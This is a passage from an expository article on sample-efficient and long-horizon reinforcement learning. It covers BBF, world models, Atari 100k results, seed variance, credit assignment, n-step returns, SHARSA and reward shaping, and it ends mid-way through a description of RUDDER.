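BBF partly resets its network every 40,000 updates, or 5,000 interactions. The last layers return to random values, and the earlier layers, which process the image, move halfway toward random values. BBF keeps the replay buffer, so the network relearns from everything the agent has seen, without the distortions that had built up.

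A freshly reset network has to catch up quickly, so BBF starts with targets that add up ten real rewards before relying on the network's own prediction. Over the next 10,000 updates, it reduces this to three rewards and raises the discount factor from 0.97 to 0.997, which lengthens the horizon from about 33 steps to about 333.

Three further measures steady the training:

- *Weight decay* shrinks every parameter slightly at each update, which limits overfitting.
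- A slowly changing copy, the *target network*, supplies the predictions in the targets, so the targets don't jump with every update.
- The network also learns to predict its own features a few steps ahead, which requires no reward.

These measures let BBF use a much larger network, with 15 image-processing layers instead of 3, each four times the standard width. When Schwarzer and colleagues enlarged the network of BBF's predecessor, which had weaker resets and lacked several other changes, its performance collapsed. Murphy ranks the larger network as the most important part of BBF, followed by the higher replay ratio and the resets.

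There is a limit to this. Feigenbaum and colleagues made BBF's layers five times wider again, and its interquartile mean fell from 0.84 to 0.72. When they instead trained five BBF networks side by side and averaged their predictions, which cancels some of the noise that the maximum exploits, the figure rose to 0.96. The gain was modest, with better scores in only 15 of the 26 games, and it took about eight times as much computing. (They used a replay ratio of 2 to save time, so these scores are below BBF's best.)

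### Practising inside a learned model

A world model is a network that predicts how the environment will respond to an action. *Optimistic World Models* (Mete, Sheikh and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual loop. The agent acts in the real environment and stores what happens. The world model then trains on the stored data. It compresses each image into a short list of numbers, the *latent state*, and learns to predict the next latent state and the reward. The policy then trains on sequences that the model generates, and the loop repeats.

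Training a policy inside a learned model of the environment uses no real interaction, and the simulated data always come from the current policy. The best-known example is DreamerV3, which DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023. Its policy trains on imagined sequences of 15 steps, and a value function estimates the return beyond them. The same settings work across many kinds of task.

The policy can only be as good as the model, though, and the model's errors add up over successive steps. If a model gets each step right 98% of the time, it gets 15 steps in a row right only about 74% of the time. Compression can also lose details that matter. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (Burchi and Timofte, 2025) shows that in Crafter, a game of gathering and building, DreamerV3's reconstructed images were missing diamonds and the arrows that skeletons shoot. The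 paper's own model keeps a grid of features for each image, and was the first to beat human experts at Crafter within 10 million steps.

World models don't solve exploration either. Mete and colleagues point out that a model can be accurate about everything the agent does and still be wrong about actions it never tries. If the model wrongly predicts that an untried action earns nothing, the agent has no reason to test it. They bias the model toward predicting high rewards, so the agent tries those actions and the real data correct the model.

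EfficientZero V2 (Wang, Liu et al., 2024) also uses its model to choose real actions. Before each move, it samples several candidate actions and simulates the branches that follow from them, a procedure called *tree search*. It divides a small number of simulated steps, 32 in the control tasks, among the candidates, repeatedly drops the weaker ones, and takes the action that comes out best. The policy network then learns to imitate that choice. The search in effect produces a label for supervised learning, although the label is only as good as the model's predictions.

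EfficientZero V2 also uses search to update old data. It searches again from stored states with its latest model and policy, and uses the result as a new estimate of the return. Early in training, and for recent experience, it uses real rewards instead, because an inaccurate model would make the estimates worse.

### Scores from 2019 to 2026

The table shows the rise in scores on Atari 100k. The figures for 2019 to 2024 come from Wang and colleagues. SimPLe, from 2019, was the first world-model agent on this test. SPR, from 2020, introduced the feature prediction that BBF later used. *From Observations to Events* (2026) presents EASimulus, a world model that also learns to predict sudden changes in the image. The other 2026 entry, from Chen, Wang and colleagues, combines several value networks and resets parameters that grow too large. The last column counts the games in which each agent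 beat the human reference.

| Agent | Year | Approach | Mean | Median | Games above human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimPLe | 2019 | World model | 0.44 | 0.14 | 2 of 26 |
| SPR | 2020 | Data reuse | 0.70 | 0.42 | 7 |
| EfficientZero | 2021 | World model and search | 1.95 | 1.09 | 14 |
| DreamerV3 | 2023 | World model | 1.12 | 0.49 | 9 |
| BBF | 2023 | Data reuse | 2.25 | 0.92 | 12 |
| EfficientZero V2 | 2024 | World model and search | 2.43 | 1.29 | 15 |
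| EASimulus | 2026 | World model | 1.82 | 0.77 | 12 |
| Chen, Wang and colleagues | 2026 | Data reuse | 1.80 | 1.05 | 14 |

EfficientZero V2 still appears to lead in late 2026. Wang and colleagues' per-game scores give it a mean of 2.68 and a median of 1.23, slightly different from the overall figures they report, but it ranks first either way. Newer papers often compare their agents with a narrower group. Chen, Wang and colleagues report the highest median in their comparison, but they leave out both versions of EfficientZero. *From Observations to Events* excludes agents that use search.

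EfficientZero V2's mean score hides large failures in some games. It scores 13.8 times the human level in Breakout and 12.4 times in Demon Attack, and these two games account for more than a third of its total human-normalized score across all 26. It scores below the human reference in 11 games. In Seaquest it earns 1,974 points, compared with the human tester's 42,055, and in Private Eye it earns 100, compared with the tester's 69,571.

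EfficientZero V2 scores 0 in Freeway, a game where a chicken has to cross a busy road. *DyMoDreamer* (2025) explains that the agent earns a reward only for a complete crossing, which random actions almost never produce within the allowed play. This is the combination-lock problem again, and practising in a model or replaying old data can't help an agent that has never seen a reward. BBF did learn Freeway, scoring 25.5 points against the tester's 29.6. No agent in the table reaches the human level in every game.

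### Robot simulations and general-purpose methods

Progress has been similar in the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated bodies that an agent must balance, swing or make walk, with a maximum of 1,000 points per task. Wang and colleagues allowed 100,000 decisions on easy tasks and 200,000 on hard ones, and gave the agents only camera images as input. EfficientZero V2 averaged 726 points over 20 tasks, and DreamerV3 averaged 499. With joint positions and speeds as input and half as many decisions, EfficientZero V2 averaged 723 and TD-MPC2, another world-model method, averaged 741. Hard tasks remained far from solved. For example, EfficientZero V2 scored 206 on making a one-legged robot hop from camera images.

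Methods that do well on one benchmark often need different settings on another. *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Fujimoto, D'Oro and colleagues, 2025) compares the standard settings of Rainbow, an Atari agent, with those of TD3, an algorithm for simulated robots. TD3's learning rate was 16 times Rainbow's, and Rainbow took 20 times as many random actions before it started learning.

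Fujimoto and colleagues' own method, MR.Q, used the same settings in 118 environments. Its network learns features that predict the next reward and the next features, as a world model might, and a value function then uses those features. MR.Q does not practise inside a world model, and it trains much faster than methods that use a full one. For a simplified version, Fujimoto and colleagues proved that accurate one-step predictions lead to accurate values, with an error at most $1/(1-\gamma)$ times the combined one-step errors. At $\gamma=0.99$ that factor is 100, so the guarantee is loose, and the working algorithm departs from the proof's assumptions.

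Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026) take a similar approach in *NASDAQ*, except that their network predicts the next observation itself. They found that an earlier method of this kind failed because measurements with large ranges dominated the training error, so the network neglected the small ones. They fixed this by rescaling every measurement. However, generality still comes with weaker results on Atari 100k, where they report a mean score of 0.93 for their method, 0.91 for MR.Q and 1.25 for DreamerV3.

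### Learning from scratch on real robots

In 2022, *DayDreamer*, by Wu, Escontrela and colleagues, showed that the Dreamer algorithm could train four physical robots without a simulator or demonstrations, using the same settings for each. A four-legged robot that started on its back learned to roll over, stand up and walk in about an hour, without anyone resetting it between attempts. After ten more minutes of training, it could withstand pushes or recover from them. Two robot arms learned to pick up and move objects from camera images in about 8 and 10 hours, with rewards only for events such as a successful grasp. A small wheeled robot learned to drive to a target in about 2 hours.

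In *A Walk in the Park*, Smith, Kostrikov and Levine used the data-reuse approach instead of a world model. They made many updates per interaction and kept them stable with regularisation and with normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network to a standard range. Their four-legged robot learned to walk in about 20 minutes, and they repeated the training on several indoor and outdoor surfaces.

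Both walking times are well below the low end of Irpan's estimate, nearly three hours, so scarce experience alone need not rule out learning on a real machine. However, the tasks suited the methods because walking gives feedback at every step, its horizon is short, and a small robot can fall without much harm. Both groups reported laboratory or short field trials, and neither tested whether a learned policy would keep working for months. For walking, training in an engineer-built simulator became the more common route to working products.

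### More computing per interaction

All these methods use more computing to learn from less experience. BBF needs about 10 hours on half of an A100, a data-centre graphics processor, to learn from less than two hours of play. Schwarzer and colleagues put the original EfficientZero at about 8.5 hours, but on four graphics processors and 512 CPU cores. *JEDI* (Lim, Shah and colleagues, 2026) lists the time per game for several world models on one A100, from 7 hours for STORM to 98 for DIAMOND and 168 for IRIS.

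Whether this computing time matters depends on the system. For a heating controller, 10 hours is trivial. For a robot that makes ten decisions a second, a replay ratio of 8 requires 80 updates a second, while BBF's reported speed works out at about 22. The robot would have to pause to train, or use a smaller network, a faster processor or fewer updates per decision.

### How much the results vary

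A single training run is an unreliable measure of a reinforcement learning method. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning That Matters* (2018), Henderson, Islam and colleagues trained one algorithm ten times on a simulated running robot, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the network's starting values and the agent's random choices. When they split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group, the two learning curves looked like the results of different algorithms. The same year, Irpan reported ten runs on a simple task, swinging up a pendulum, in which seven worked and three failed although only the seed differed.

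Researchers now usually run several seeds and report ranges, but published scores for the same agent still differ a lot. The mean score of DreamerV3 on Atari 100k is 0.97 in the tests by Mete and colleagues, 1.12 in the table by Wang and colleagues, 1.15 in *From Observations to Events* and 1.25 in *DyMoDreamer*. Some of this 0.28 spread comes from different versions of the code, but it is larger than the 0.21 by which EASimulus beats the agent it builds on. *Mixture-of-World Models* (2026) reran STORM with the official code and settings and got a mean of 1.14, while *DyMoDreamer* lists 1.27.

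Choosing the best settings also raises scores. For each game, Lim and colleagues report the better result of two batch sizes. Even if both sizes were equally good, this would raise the expected score by about 0.56 standard deviations.

*JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026), a much larger study of setting choices, shows the same problem. It compares methods that learn offline or by imitation, and bases its score for each environment on the best quarter of the settings tried. An engineer who picked settings without a search should therefore expect lower scores. If scores across settings followed a bell curve, the average of the top quarter would be about 1.27 standard deviations above that of a typical setting. Even after this selection, the offline method BCQ scored 1.13 on the game Asterix and only 0.01 on Amidar.

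Settings can matter as much as new ideas. Schwarzer and colleagues note that two earlier agents beat the best methods of their time on Atari 100k just by changing the settings of existing algorithms. Some researchers also adjust their method to a particular game. For example, *DyMoDreamer* uses a special exploration rule for Freeway, as an earlier agent did, but still scored only 6.4 points there.

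Methods tuned on 26 games may work only on those games. Schwarzer and colleagues tested for this by running BBF on 29 Atari games that they had not used in its design. These games were harder, but BBF still roughly matched the original DQN agent, which had played 500 times as long. BBF's design choices generally helped even more than they had on the original 26. Making the controls randomly repeat some actions hardly changed its scores. This is good evidence that BBF isn't narrowly fitted to the 26 games, but the tests covered only Atari games.

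### Why tuning costs more on a real system

The limit of 100,000 decisions applies only to the final run. Developers can try hundreds of settings before it, because an Atari emulator costs little to run and restarts instantly whenever a game ends. On a real system, every trial uses up real experience:

$$\text{total interactions}=\text{settings tried}\times\text{seeds per setting}\times\text{interactions per run}$$

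Testing ten settings with three seeds each, at 100,000 interactions per run, takes 3 million interactions. That is about 83 hours for a robot making ten decisions a second, and about 86 years for a heating controller making one every 15 minutes.

Testing each setting with one random seed instead of several uses fewer interactions but makes the choice of setting less reliable. If a good setting fails three times in ten, as in Irpan's pendulum test, an engineer who tries it once has a 30% chance of discarding it. With three seeds, the chance that all of them fail is about 3%.

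The right amount of data reuse, or replay ratio, also has to be found by trial. Chen, Wang and colleagues tested ratios of 1, 2, 4 and 8 on four Atari games. A ratio of 4 worked better than the lower ones in Alien and Amidar, performance in Bank Heist kept improving up to 8, and a low ratio worked best in Breakout. An engineer doesn't know in advance which ratio will suit a new machine, so the search for settings can use up much of the experience that the method saves in the final run.

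Methods such as DreamerV3 and MR.Q, which keep the same settings across many tasks, reduce the need for tuning the most. DayDreamer used one configuration on four different robots, which is the best evidence that fixed settings can work on hardware. Engineers can also tune in a simulator and carry the settings over, if the simulator behaves enough like the real system.

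## Delayed rewards and the problem of long horizons

Even with plenty of data, an agent may struggle to work out which of its actions produced a reward that arrived much later. Marvin Minsky described this credit assignment problem in 1961. Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that most decision problems take a long time to finish and give feedback late, with little indication of what caused it. That makes it hard to tell a good decision from good luck. Agents trace rewards back in time with Monte Carlo returns or bootstrapping, but as the delay grows, Monte Carlo returns get noisier and bootstrapping accumulates more error.

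### Monte Carlo returns and noise

A Monte Carlo return contains no predictions, so it is an *unbiased* estimate, and its average over many episodes approaches the true expected return. Any single return can still be far off because it depends on everything that happened after the action.

Suppose an agent chooses between two actions, and one of them raises the final result by 1. The episode then runs for 100 more steps, and each step adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 that has nothing to do with the choice. The variances of independent noise add up, so the return has a variance of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. If the agent tries each action in $n$ episodes and compares the two averages, the typical error in the difference is

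$$\sqrt{\frac{10^2}{n}+\frac{10^2}{n}}=10\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

This falls to 0.5 when $n$ is 800, so the agent needs about 800 episodes per action to estimate an effect of 1 with that precision. Even then, the worse action will look better about 2% of the time.

The example is about the size of the heating problem, where a controller that acts every fifteen minutes makes 96 decisions a day. Running 1,600 one-day episodes would take more than four years and settle only one choice in one situation. The number of episodes needed also grows in proportion to the delay, so with 1,000 noisy steps the agent would need 8,000 episodes per action.

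### Bootstrapping and accumulated error

Bootstrapping replaces most of the observed return with a prediction. The target $r+\gamma V(s')$ contains the noise of one step, which has a standard deviation of 1 in the example. If the predictions for the next states were already accurate, 8 episodes per action would be enough. The predictions can become accurate because each one is learned from every episode that passed through its state, whatever the agent did before reaching it.

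At the start of training, however, the predictions are wrong, and correct ones spread slowly. For example, a chain of 1,000 states might have a single reward at the end and predictions that all start at 0. If each sweep updates every state once, using the predictions from the previous sweep, only the last state has a prediction above 0 after the first sweep. After the second sweep the last two do, and the first state's prediction doesn't change until sweep 1,000. With a table of states, updating from the end to the start would correct every prediction in one pass. But agents with a replay buffer usually draw their steps in random order, and a neural network can't store each value exactly.

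Each update is an approximate fit, and as *GTRL* (2026) notes, its error passes into the next one. If every update adds an error of up to $\varepsilon$, the total error at the start of a long chain can reach

$$\varepsilon\,(1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots)=\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

which is 100 times the error of a single update when $\gamma$ is 0.99. Errors of opposite sign partly cancel, but the maximum over actions in Q-learning favours overestimates and pushes many of them in the same direction.

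Statisticians call this kind of systematic error *bias* and the random spread of an estimate *variance*. More data reliably reduces variance but may not reduce the bias from bootstrapping, because the training targets come from the network itself.

### What discounting gives up

A lower discount factor reduces the noise from distant steps and lowers the bound on accumulated error, but it also shrinks the delayed rewards that the agent is supposed to learn from. At $\gamma=0.99$, a reward 1,000 steps away keeps $0.99^{1000}$ of its weight, or about 0.004%. For a robot that makes ten decisions a second, that reward is only 100 seconds away.

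Discounting can make the noise problem worse. In the example with 100 noisy steps, a discount factor of 0.99 lowers the standard deviation of the return from 10 to 6.6. But it also shrinks the effect of the action from 1 to 0.37, because that effect arrives at the end. Measuring the effect with the same relative precision takes about 2,600 episodes per action instead of 800.

Long horizons also make the differences between actions smaller and harder for a network to represent. Suppose the only reward is 1 for reaching a goal 1,000 steps away. At $\gamma=0.99$, the value of the best action is about 0.00004, and wasting one step lowers it by 1%. *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (Zhou, Dong and Kao, 2026) describes the general pattern, in which the advantage of any single action shrinks exponentially with the distance to the goal.

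Raising $\gamma$ from 0.99 to 0.999 keeps 37% of the value of a reward 1,000 steps away, but it also raises the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ in the error bound from 100 to 1,000. Designers therefore often choose a discount factor that helps the agent learn, even if they care as much about later results as early ones.

### Settings between the two extremes

An *n-step return* adds up $n$ real rewards before it relies on a prediction:

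$$G_t^{(n)}=r_t+\gamma r_{t+1}+\dots+\gamma^{n-1}r_{t+n-1}+\gamma^n V(s_{t+n})$$

With $n=1$ this is ordinary bootstrapping, and when $n$ reaches the end of the episode it is the Monte Carlo return. The table shows the trade-off for an undiscounted task with 1,000 steps, a reward at the end, and noise of standard deviation 1 per step.

| Real rewards per target ($n$) | Noise in one target | Updates to carry the reward back to the start |
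|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 100 |
| 100 | 10 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 31.6 | 1 |

A *λ-return* (lambda-return) averages the n-step returns of every length instead of choosing one. If $N$ steps remain in the episode,

$$G_t^{\lambda}=(1-\lambda)\sum_{n=1}^{N-1}\lambda^{n-1}G_t^{(n)}+\lambda^{N-1}G_t$$

The $\lambda$-return is a weighted average of returns that look ahead different numbers of steps before bootstrapping. Each extra step multiplies the weight by $\lambda$, a number between 0 and 1. Setting $\lambda=0$ gives one-step bootstrapping, and $\lambda=1$ gives the Monte Carlo return. At $\lambda=0.95$, the average lookahead is about 20 steps in a long episode.

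Policy-gradient methods such as PPO commonly use a version called *generalised advantage estimation*. The *advantage* of an action is how much better it turns out than the policy's average in that state. The method starts from the one-step gaps $\delta_t=r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$ and adds them up with decreasing weight:

$$A_t=\delta_t+\gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1}+(\gamma\lambda)^2\delta_{t+2}+\dots$$

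An episode with three steps left might have rewards of 1, 0 and 2, predictions of 5, 6 and 5 for the three states, and $\gamma=0.9$. The gaps are then 1.4, −1.5 and −3. With $\lambda=0$, the first action has an advantage of 1.4, so the update makes it more likely. With $\lambda=1$, its advantage is −2.38, so the update makes it less likely. With $\lambda=0.5$, its advantage is 0.12, which is almost neutral. The same experience can therefore make an action more or less likely, depending on how much the designer trusts the predictions.

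No single value of $\lambda$ works for every problem. *Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability* (2026) analyses a control problem with hidden state and finds that performance changes sharply within a narrow range of $\lambda$, and that the location of this range depends on how long past events keep affecting the environment.

Old data can also bias n-step targets, which include the rewards from the actions the agent originally took next, even if the current policy would act differently. A good action can therefore look bad because poor ones followed it. Abraham, Shi and Finn (2026), in *Long-Horizon Q-Learning*, describe this as wrongly assuming that the agent will keep behaving as it did in the old data. Reweighting the data removes the bias but becomes unreliable over many steps.

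Some methods avoid this bias by learning the value of a whole sequence of actions, known as a *chunk*. The recorded rewards then belong to exactly the actions that the network evaluates, as *Reinforcement Learning with Action Chunking* (2025) explains. According to *Chunk-Guided Q-Learning* (2026), chunks of $h$ actions reduce the error factor from $1/(1-\gamma)$ to $1/(1-\gamma^h)$. At $\gamma=0.99$, chunks of 10 lower it from 100 to about 10.5. The drawback is that an agent that commits to ten actions can't react to anything that happens during them. (Another family of methods changes the reward itself, so that it arrives closer to the action that earned it.)

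### A test with a billion steps of data

If long horizons merely made learning slower, enough data and a large enough network should overcome them, as they have in much of supervised learning. Park, Frans and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, tested this with offline reinforcement learning. They chose four of the hardest tasks in OGBench, a public suite of simulated robot problems, or made existing ones harder:

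- A robot arm moves eight cubes to target positions.
- The arm solves Lights Out, a puzzle in which pressing a button also flips its neighbours, on a board of 20 buttons.
- The arm solves the same puzzle with 24 buttons.
- A humanoid robot walks through a giant maze, which can take up to 4,000 steps.

In each task the agent must reach a given goal in as few steps as possible, with no rewards for progress along the way. Scripted controllers collected up to one billion steps of data per task, 1,000 times the usual amount, by moving random cubes, pressing random buttons or walking to random places. Each method was trained on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion steps and tested on five goals per task.

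The experiments began with four standard methods, which the table lists first, followed by methods that shorten the horizon. Flow BC only imitates the recorded actions. IQL and SAC+BC learn value functions by bootstrapping and keep the policy close to the data. CRL learns which states the recorded behaviour tends to reach, without bootstrapping. The scores are average success rates in percent with one billion steps of data, or 100 million in the maze column.

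| Method | Eight cubes | 20 buttons | 24 buttons | Maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow BC | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| IQL | 0 | 19 | 12 | 17 |
| CRL | 0 | 19 | 12 | 76 |
| SAC+BC | 0 | 16 | 16 | 36 |
| SAC+BC with n-step returns | 0 | 71 | 36 | 91 |
| Two-level flow BC | 27 | 5 | 4 | 27 |
| HIQL (two-level IQL) | 22 | 10 | 10 | 76 |
| SHARSA | 21 | 96 | 71 | 53 |
| Double SHARSA | 16 | 98 | 72 | 68 |

None of the four standard methods moved the cubes successfully. On the smaller puzzle, flow BC failed completely, while IQL, CRL and SAC+BC scored between 16% and 19% because they usually solved one of the five goals and never the other four. CRL did well in the maze, but its results had a standard deviation of 39 percentage points across random seeds.

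Larger networks didn't fix this. Training SAC+BC with up to 591 million parameters, 35 times the standard size, took eight days per run and helped on some tasks, but the success rate on the cubes stayed near zero. The researchers also tried transformers (the architecture behind language models), different learning rates, larger batches and training for five times as long. Several of these changes helped in the maze, but none helped across all four tasks as much as a shorter horizon did.

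With data from the same scripts, these methods generally succeeded on versions with two cubes or 16 buttons, and they improved with more data. This suggests that the scripts produce good enough data, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the horizon, because a task with eight cubes also has far more possible arrangements than a task with two.

### Measuring the build-up of error

In a smaller experiment, Park, Frans and colleagues separated the horizon from other kinds of difficulty. They built a combination lock with between 256 and 4,096 states in a row and two actions in each. The right action moves the agent one state forward, and the wrong one sends it back to the start. The agent receives a reward of -1 for every step until it reaches the end, and rewards are not discounted. The data covered every state and action evenly, so the agent didn't have to explore.

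Researchers trained DQN on a combination-lock task with one-step and 64-step targets. Both versions have the same correct answer, but with 4,096 states the one-step version depends on a chain of about 4,096 updates and the 64-step version on a chain of 64. As the number of states grew, the success rate of one-step DQN fell faster.

The gap between the network's prediction and its training target was similar for both versions, but the gap between the prediction and the true value was much larger for one-step DQN and grew with the distance from the end. Training error can therefore look fine while the values are badly wrong. If each state's prediction were off by 0.01 relative to the next one, always in the same direction, the error at the start of a 4,096-state lock would be about 41.

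Errors of that size matter because the agent has to distinguish very similar values. In the first state, a wrong action wastes only one step, so the two actions have true values of about −4,095 and −4,096. The agent needs its most precise predictions in the states where the accumulated error is largest.

Larger networks, lower learning rates and slower target networks gave little or no improvement. Park, Frans and colleagues acknowledge that a very large network trained very slowly might still learn the task with one-step updates, so the experiment shows only that these updates scale poorly.

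### Why next-token prediction avoids this

In the first stage of training, language models learn by predicting the next token, a word or part of a word, in existing text. Even in a passage of 4,096 tokens, errors do not pass from one position to another, because the text supplies the correct token at every position. A wrong prediction for token 4,000 does not change the target for token 1.

In the lock, the target for the first state consists almost entirely of the network's prediction for the second state, which depends on its prediction for the third, and so on to the end. Recording more steps gives a bootstrapping agent more targets that contain its own mistakes, whereas more text gives a language model more correct answers to learn from.

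Errors can still build up when a trained language model generates text, because each token it produces becomes part of its next input. These errors affect its output but not its training targets, which remain correct. An imitation policy such as flow BC also trains on targets free of these errors, but its errors can build up when it is used.

### What SHARSA changed

Park, Frans and colleagues distinguish two horizons. The value horizon is the number of updates needed to carry a reward back to the first action. The policy horizon concerns how hard it is to map a situation and a distant goal directly to the next small movement, even with perfect value estimates.

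*Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* introduces SHARSA, a method that shortens the horizon for both the policy and the value function. A high-level policy proposes an intermediate state to reach 25 or 50 steps later, and a low-level policy chooses the actions that lead there. Both policies learn by imitating the data. To improve on imitation, SHARSA samples 32 intermediate states from the high-level policy and picks the one with the highest predicted value. The value function learns from n-step returns of the same length, so with 50-step returns, a reward at the end of a 4,000-step walk through a maze reaches the start in about 80 updates instead of 4,000. Double SHARSA adds a similar selection step for individual actions.

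The effect of changing one horizon at a time depended on the task. Adding n-step returns to SAC+BC, while keeping the network size and the rest of the training objective the same, raised its score from 16% to 71% on the smaller puzzle and from 36% to 91% in the maze, but didn't help with the cubes. Splitting the imitation policy into two levels raised the score on the cubes from 0% to 27% but barely helped with the puzzles.

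SHARSA did best on both puzzles, but SAC+BC with n-step returns clearly beat it in the maze, and simple two-level imitation did slightly better on the cubes at one billion steps. SHARSA's score on the cubes fell from 36% to 21% when the data grew from 100 million to one billion steps, and nearly all of its successes there came on one of the five goals. No method solved the fifth goal of the larger puzzle.

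The researchers also made the conditions much easier than a real system would face. The agents received exact positions instead of camera images, along with a ready-made description of the goal. The researchers removed test goals that might require generalising beyond the data. For most methods, they tuned the setting that keeps the agent close to the data separately for each task. A real robot making ten decisions a second would need more than three years to collect a billion steps. Because standard methods failed even under these conditions, the study is good evidence that long horizons are an obstacle in their own right. It is weaker evidence of how well SHARSA would work with noisy sensors and a small log.

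### Objections and follow-up work

Later studies have stayed in simulation or theory, and many use the same benchmark suite. Two independent researchers, Nidadala and Guthi (2026), objected directly in *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, proving that learning from short segments can hide the information an agent needs, even with unlimited data. In one of their examples, a greedy action earns 1 at each step, but taking it even once brings a penalty of 50 at the end. A learner that counts only the first 11 rewards prefers a greedy policy that totals −39 to a patient policy that totals 0.

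The proofs apply to learners that ignore everything after the segment, so they are less damaging to n-step returns than they may seem. An n-step target adds a predicted value for the state where the segment ends, and that prediction can carry the penalty back if the state records whether the agent was greedy. SHARSA does have a related weakness, as its developers acknowledge, because it assumes that the recorded behaviour is close to the best possible within each segment.

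The segment length $n$ is hard to choose in advance. In *Transitive RL* (Park, Oberai and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up from the same Berkeley group, the best $n$ differed from task to task. Abraham and colleagues found that performance in the giant maze got worse as $n$ grew, whereas SAC+BC with 50-step returns did very well there in the earlier study. The two experiments used different training set-ups, which probably explains the difference.

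Abraham and colleagues keep one-step targets and add a check based on longer stretches of recorded behaviour. Acting optimally from now on can't be worse on average than following the recorded actions for a while and then acting optimally. If a predicted value falls below what a recorded stretch achieved, training pushes it up. The check doesn't lower the prediction when the recorded actions did poorly, which avoids the bias of n-step returns. But in a random environment, a lucky recording can push a value too high. In *Decoupled Q-Chunking*, Li, Park and Levine (2025) instead learn the value of long chunks of actions but let the policy commit to only a few actions at a time, so it can still react. Their method beat earlier ones on six of the hardest OGBench environments.

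*Transitive RL* goes further by changing how the number of updates grows. In a deterministic task where the only reward is 1 for reaching a goal $d$ steps away, the value is $\gamma^d$. The value of a 1,000-step path is therefore the product of the values of its two 500-step halves:

$$\gamma^{1000}=\gamma^{500}\times\gamma^{500}$$

About ten halvings reduce a 1,000-step path to single steps, so in the best case ten rounds of updates replace 1,000. Park, Oberai and colleagues compared this method with Monte Carlo learning and one-step bootstrapping on the billion-step datasets. On the smaller puzzle, the new method succeeded 97% of the time, Monte Carlo 47% and bootstrapping 19%. On the larger puzzle, the rates were 51%, 37% and 13%. In the maze, the new method and Monte Carlo both reached 79%, and bootstrapping reached 3%.

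Monte Carlo learning did well here partly because the tasks contain little of the noise in the heating example. The training target is the number of steps between two recorded states, so it varies mainly with how directly the recorded behaviour got from one to the other. The halving method also depends on this setting, since it applies only to reaching goals and its values become biased when the environment is random.

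Splitting a path at the wrong place causes errors too. *GTRL* points out that a learner searching all possible midpoints tends to pick one that it overvalues, and that multiplying the values of the two halves then combines their errors. *Transitive RL* considers only midpoints on the same recorded path. *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) also trains the values of short segments before the values of the longer segments they form. This procedure alone recovers only the value of the recorded behaviour, so the method needs a second training objective to combine parts of different recordings into better routes.

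Zhou and colleagues found a separate problem with learning the policy. In goal-reaching tasks, developers usually create training examples by labelling a recorded action with a state that the agent reached later. The further away that state is, the less information it gives about the action. An agent can place three cubes in six different orders, or eight cubes in 40,320, and end with the same arrangement, so the final arrangement doesn't show which cube to pick up first.

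To test whether this matters, Zhou and colleagues gave trained policies a perfect planner that always supplied a nearby intermediate goal. Imitation policies trained on distant goals still did much worse than those trained on near ones, even though every goal in the test was nearby. Training on distant goals had made the policies less sensitive to the goal and more reliant on the current state. Performance dropped less for policies trained with reinforcement learning, though how much less depended on the training objective. Zhou and colleagues then trained long-horizon policies to match how strongly a short-horizon policy responds to changes in its inputs. This improved results across 16 simulated environments, most of all in tasks that involve handling several objects.

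## Methods that redistribute credit to earlier actions

Monte Carlo returns, bootstrapping and n-step returns all assign credit for a reward to earlier actions, and with discounting, more recent actions get more of it. Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019) point out in *Hindsight Credit Assignment* that an action's recency is only a rough guide to whether it caused the reward. Other methods try to identify which earlier actions mattered, or change the reward or the goal so that useful feedback arrives sooner.

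A small game helps compare these methods. An agent passes a key at step 5 and picks it up half the time. At step 50 it may reach a locked door, which opens only with the key and gives a reward of 1. An agent with the key reaches the door in 80% of episodes. The average return is 0.8 with the key, 0 without it and 0.4 overall, so picking up the key has an advantage of 0.4 and walking past it has an advantage of −0.4. A good method should find these two advantages quickly, even though the reward comes 45 steps later.

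### Reward shaping that keeps the best policy

The oldest approach is to add rewards by hand, which can go wrong. If a designer rewards the agent for each step toward a door but doesn't penalize steps away from it, the agent can get more reward by walking back and forth than by opening the door.

*Potential-based* reward shaping avoids this. The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and adds $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the reward whenever the agent moves from $s$ to $s'$. Over an episode of $T$ steps, the discounted bonuses add up to

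$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\,[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)]=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. If final states have a potential of 0, the bonuses add up to $-\Phi(s_0)$, whatever the agent did. They therefore shift the return of every policy by the same amount, and the best policy doesn't change.

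In the key game, without discounting, a designer might give a potential of 0.5 to every state in which the agent holds the key. Picking up the key then earns 0.5 immediately. Opening the door earns 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and an agent that never finds the door loses the 0.5 when the episode ends. The method would also have removed the incentive to tip the block in Irpan's example, because the agent would later have lost whatever reward it gained by raising the block's bottom face.

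The designer still has to know that the key matters. The ideal potential is the value function of the best policy. With it, the best action earns an average immediate reward of 0 and every other action earns less, so the agent can choose well by looking only at immediate rewards. But a designer who already had that function would not need to train the agent.

### RUDDER

*RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) replaces the hand-made bonus with a learned one. It trains an LSTM, a network that reads a sequence step by step and keeps a memory of it, on finished episodes. The LSTM learns to predict each episode's final return from the states and actions so far. This is supervised learning, since the return is known once the episode is over.

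The agent's new reward at each step is the change in the LSTM's prediction:

$$r'_t=\hat g_t-\hat g_{t-1}$$

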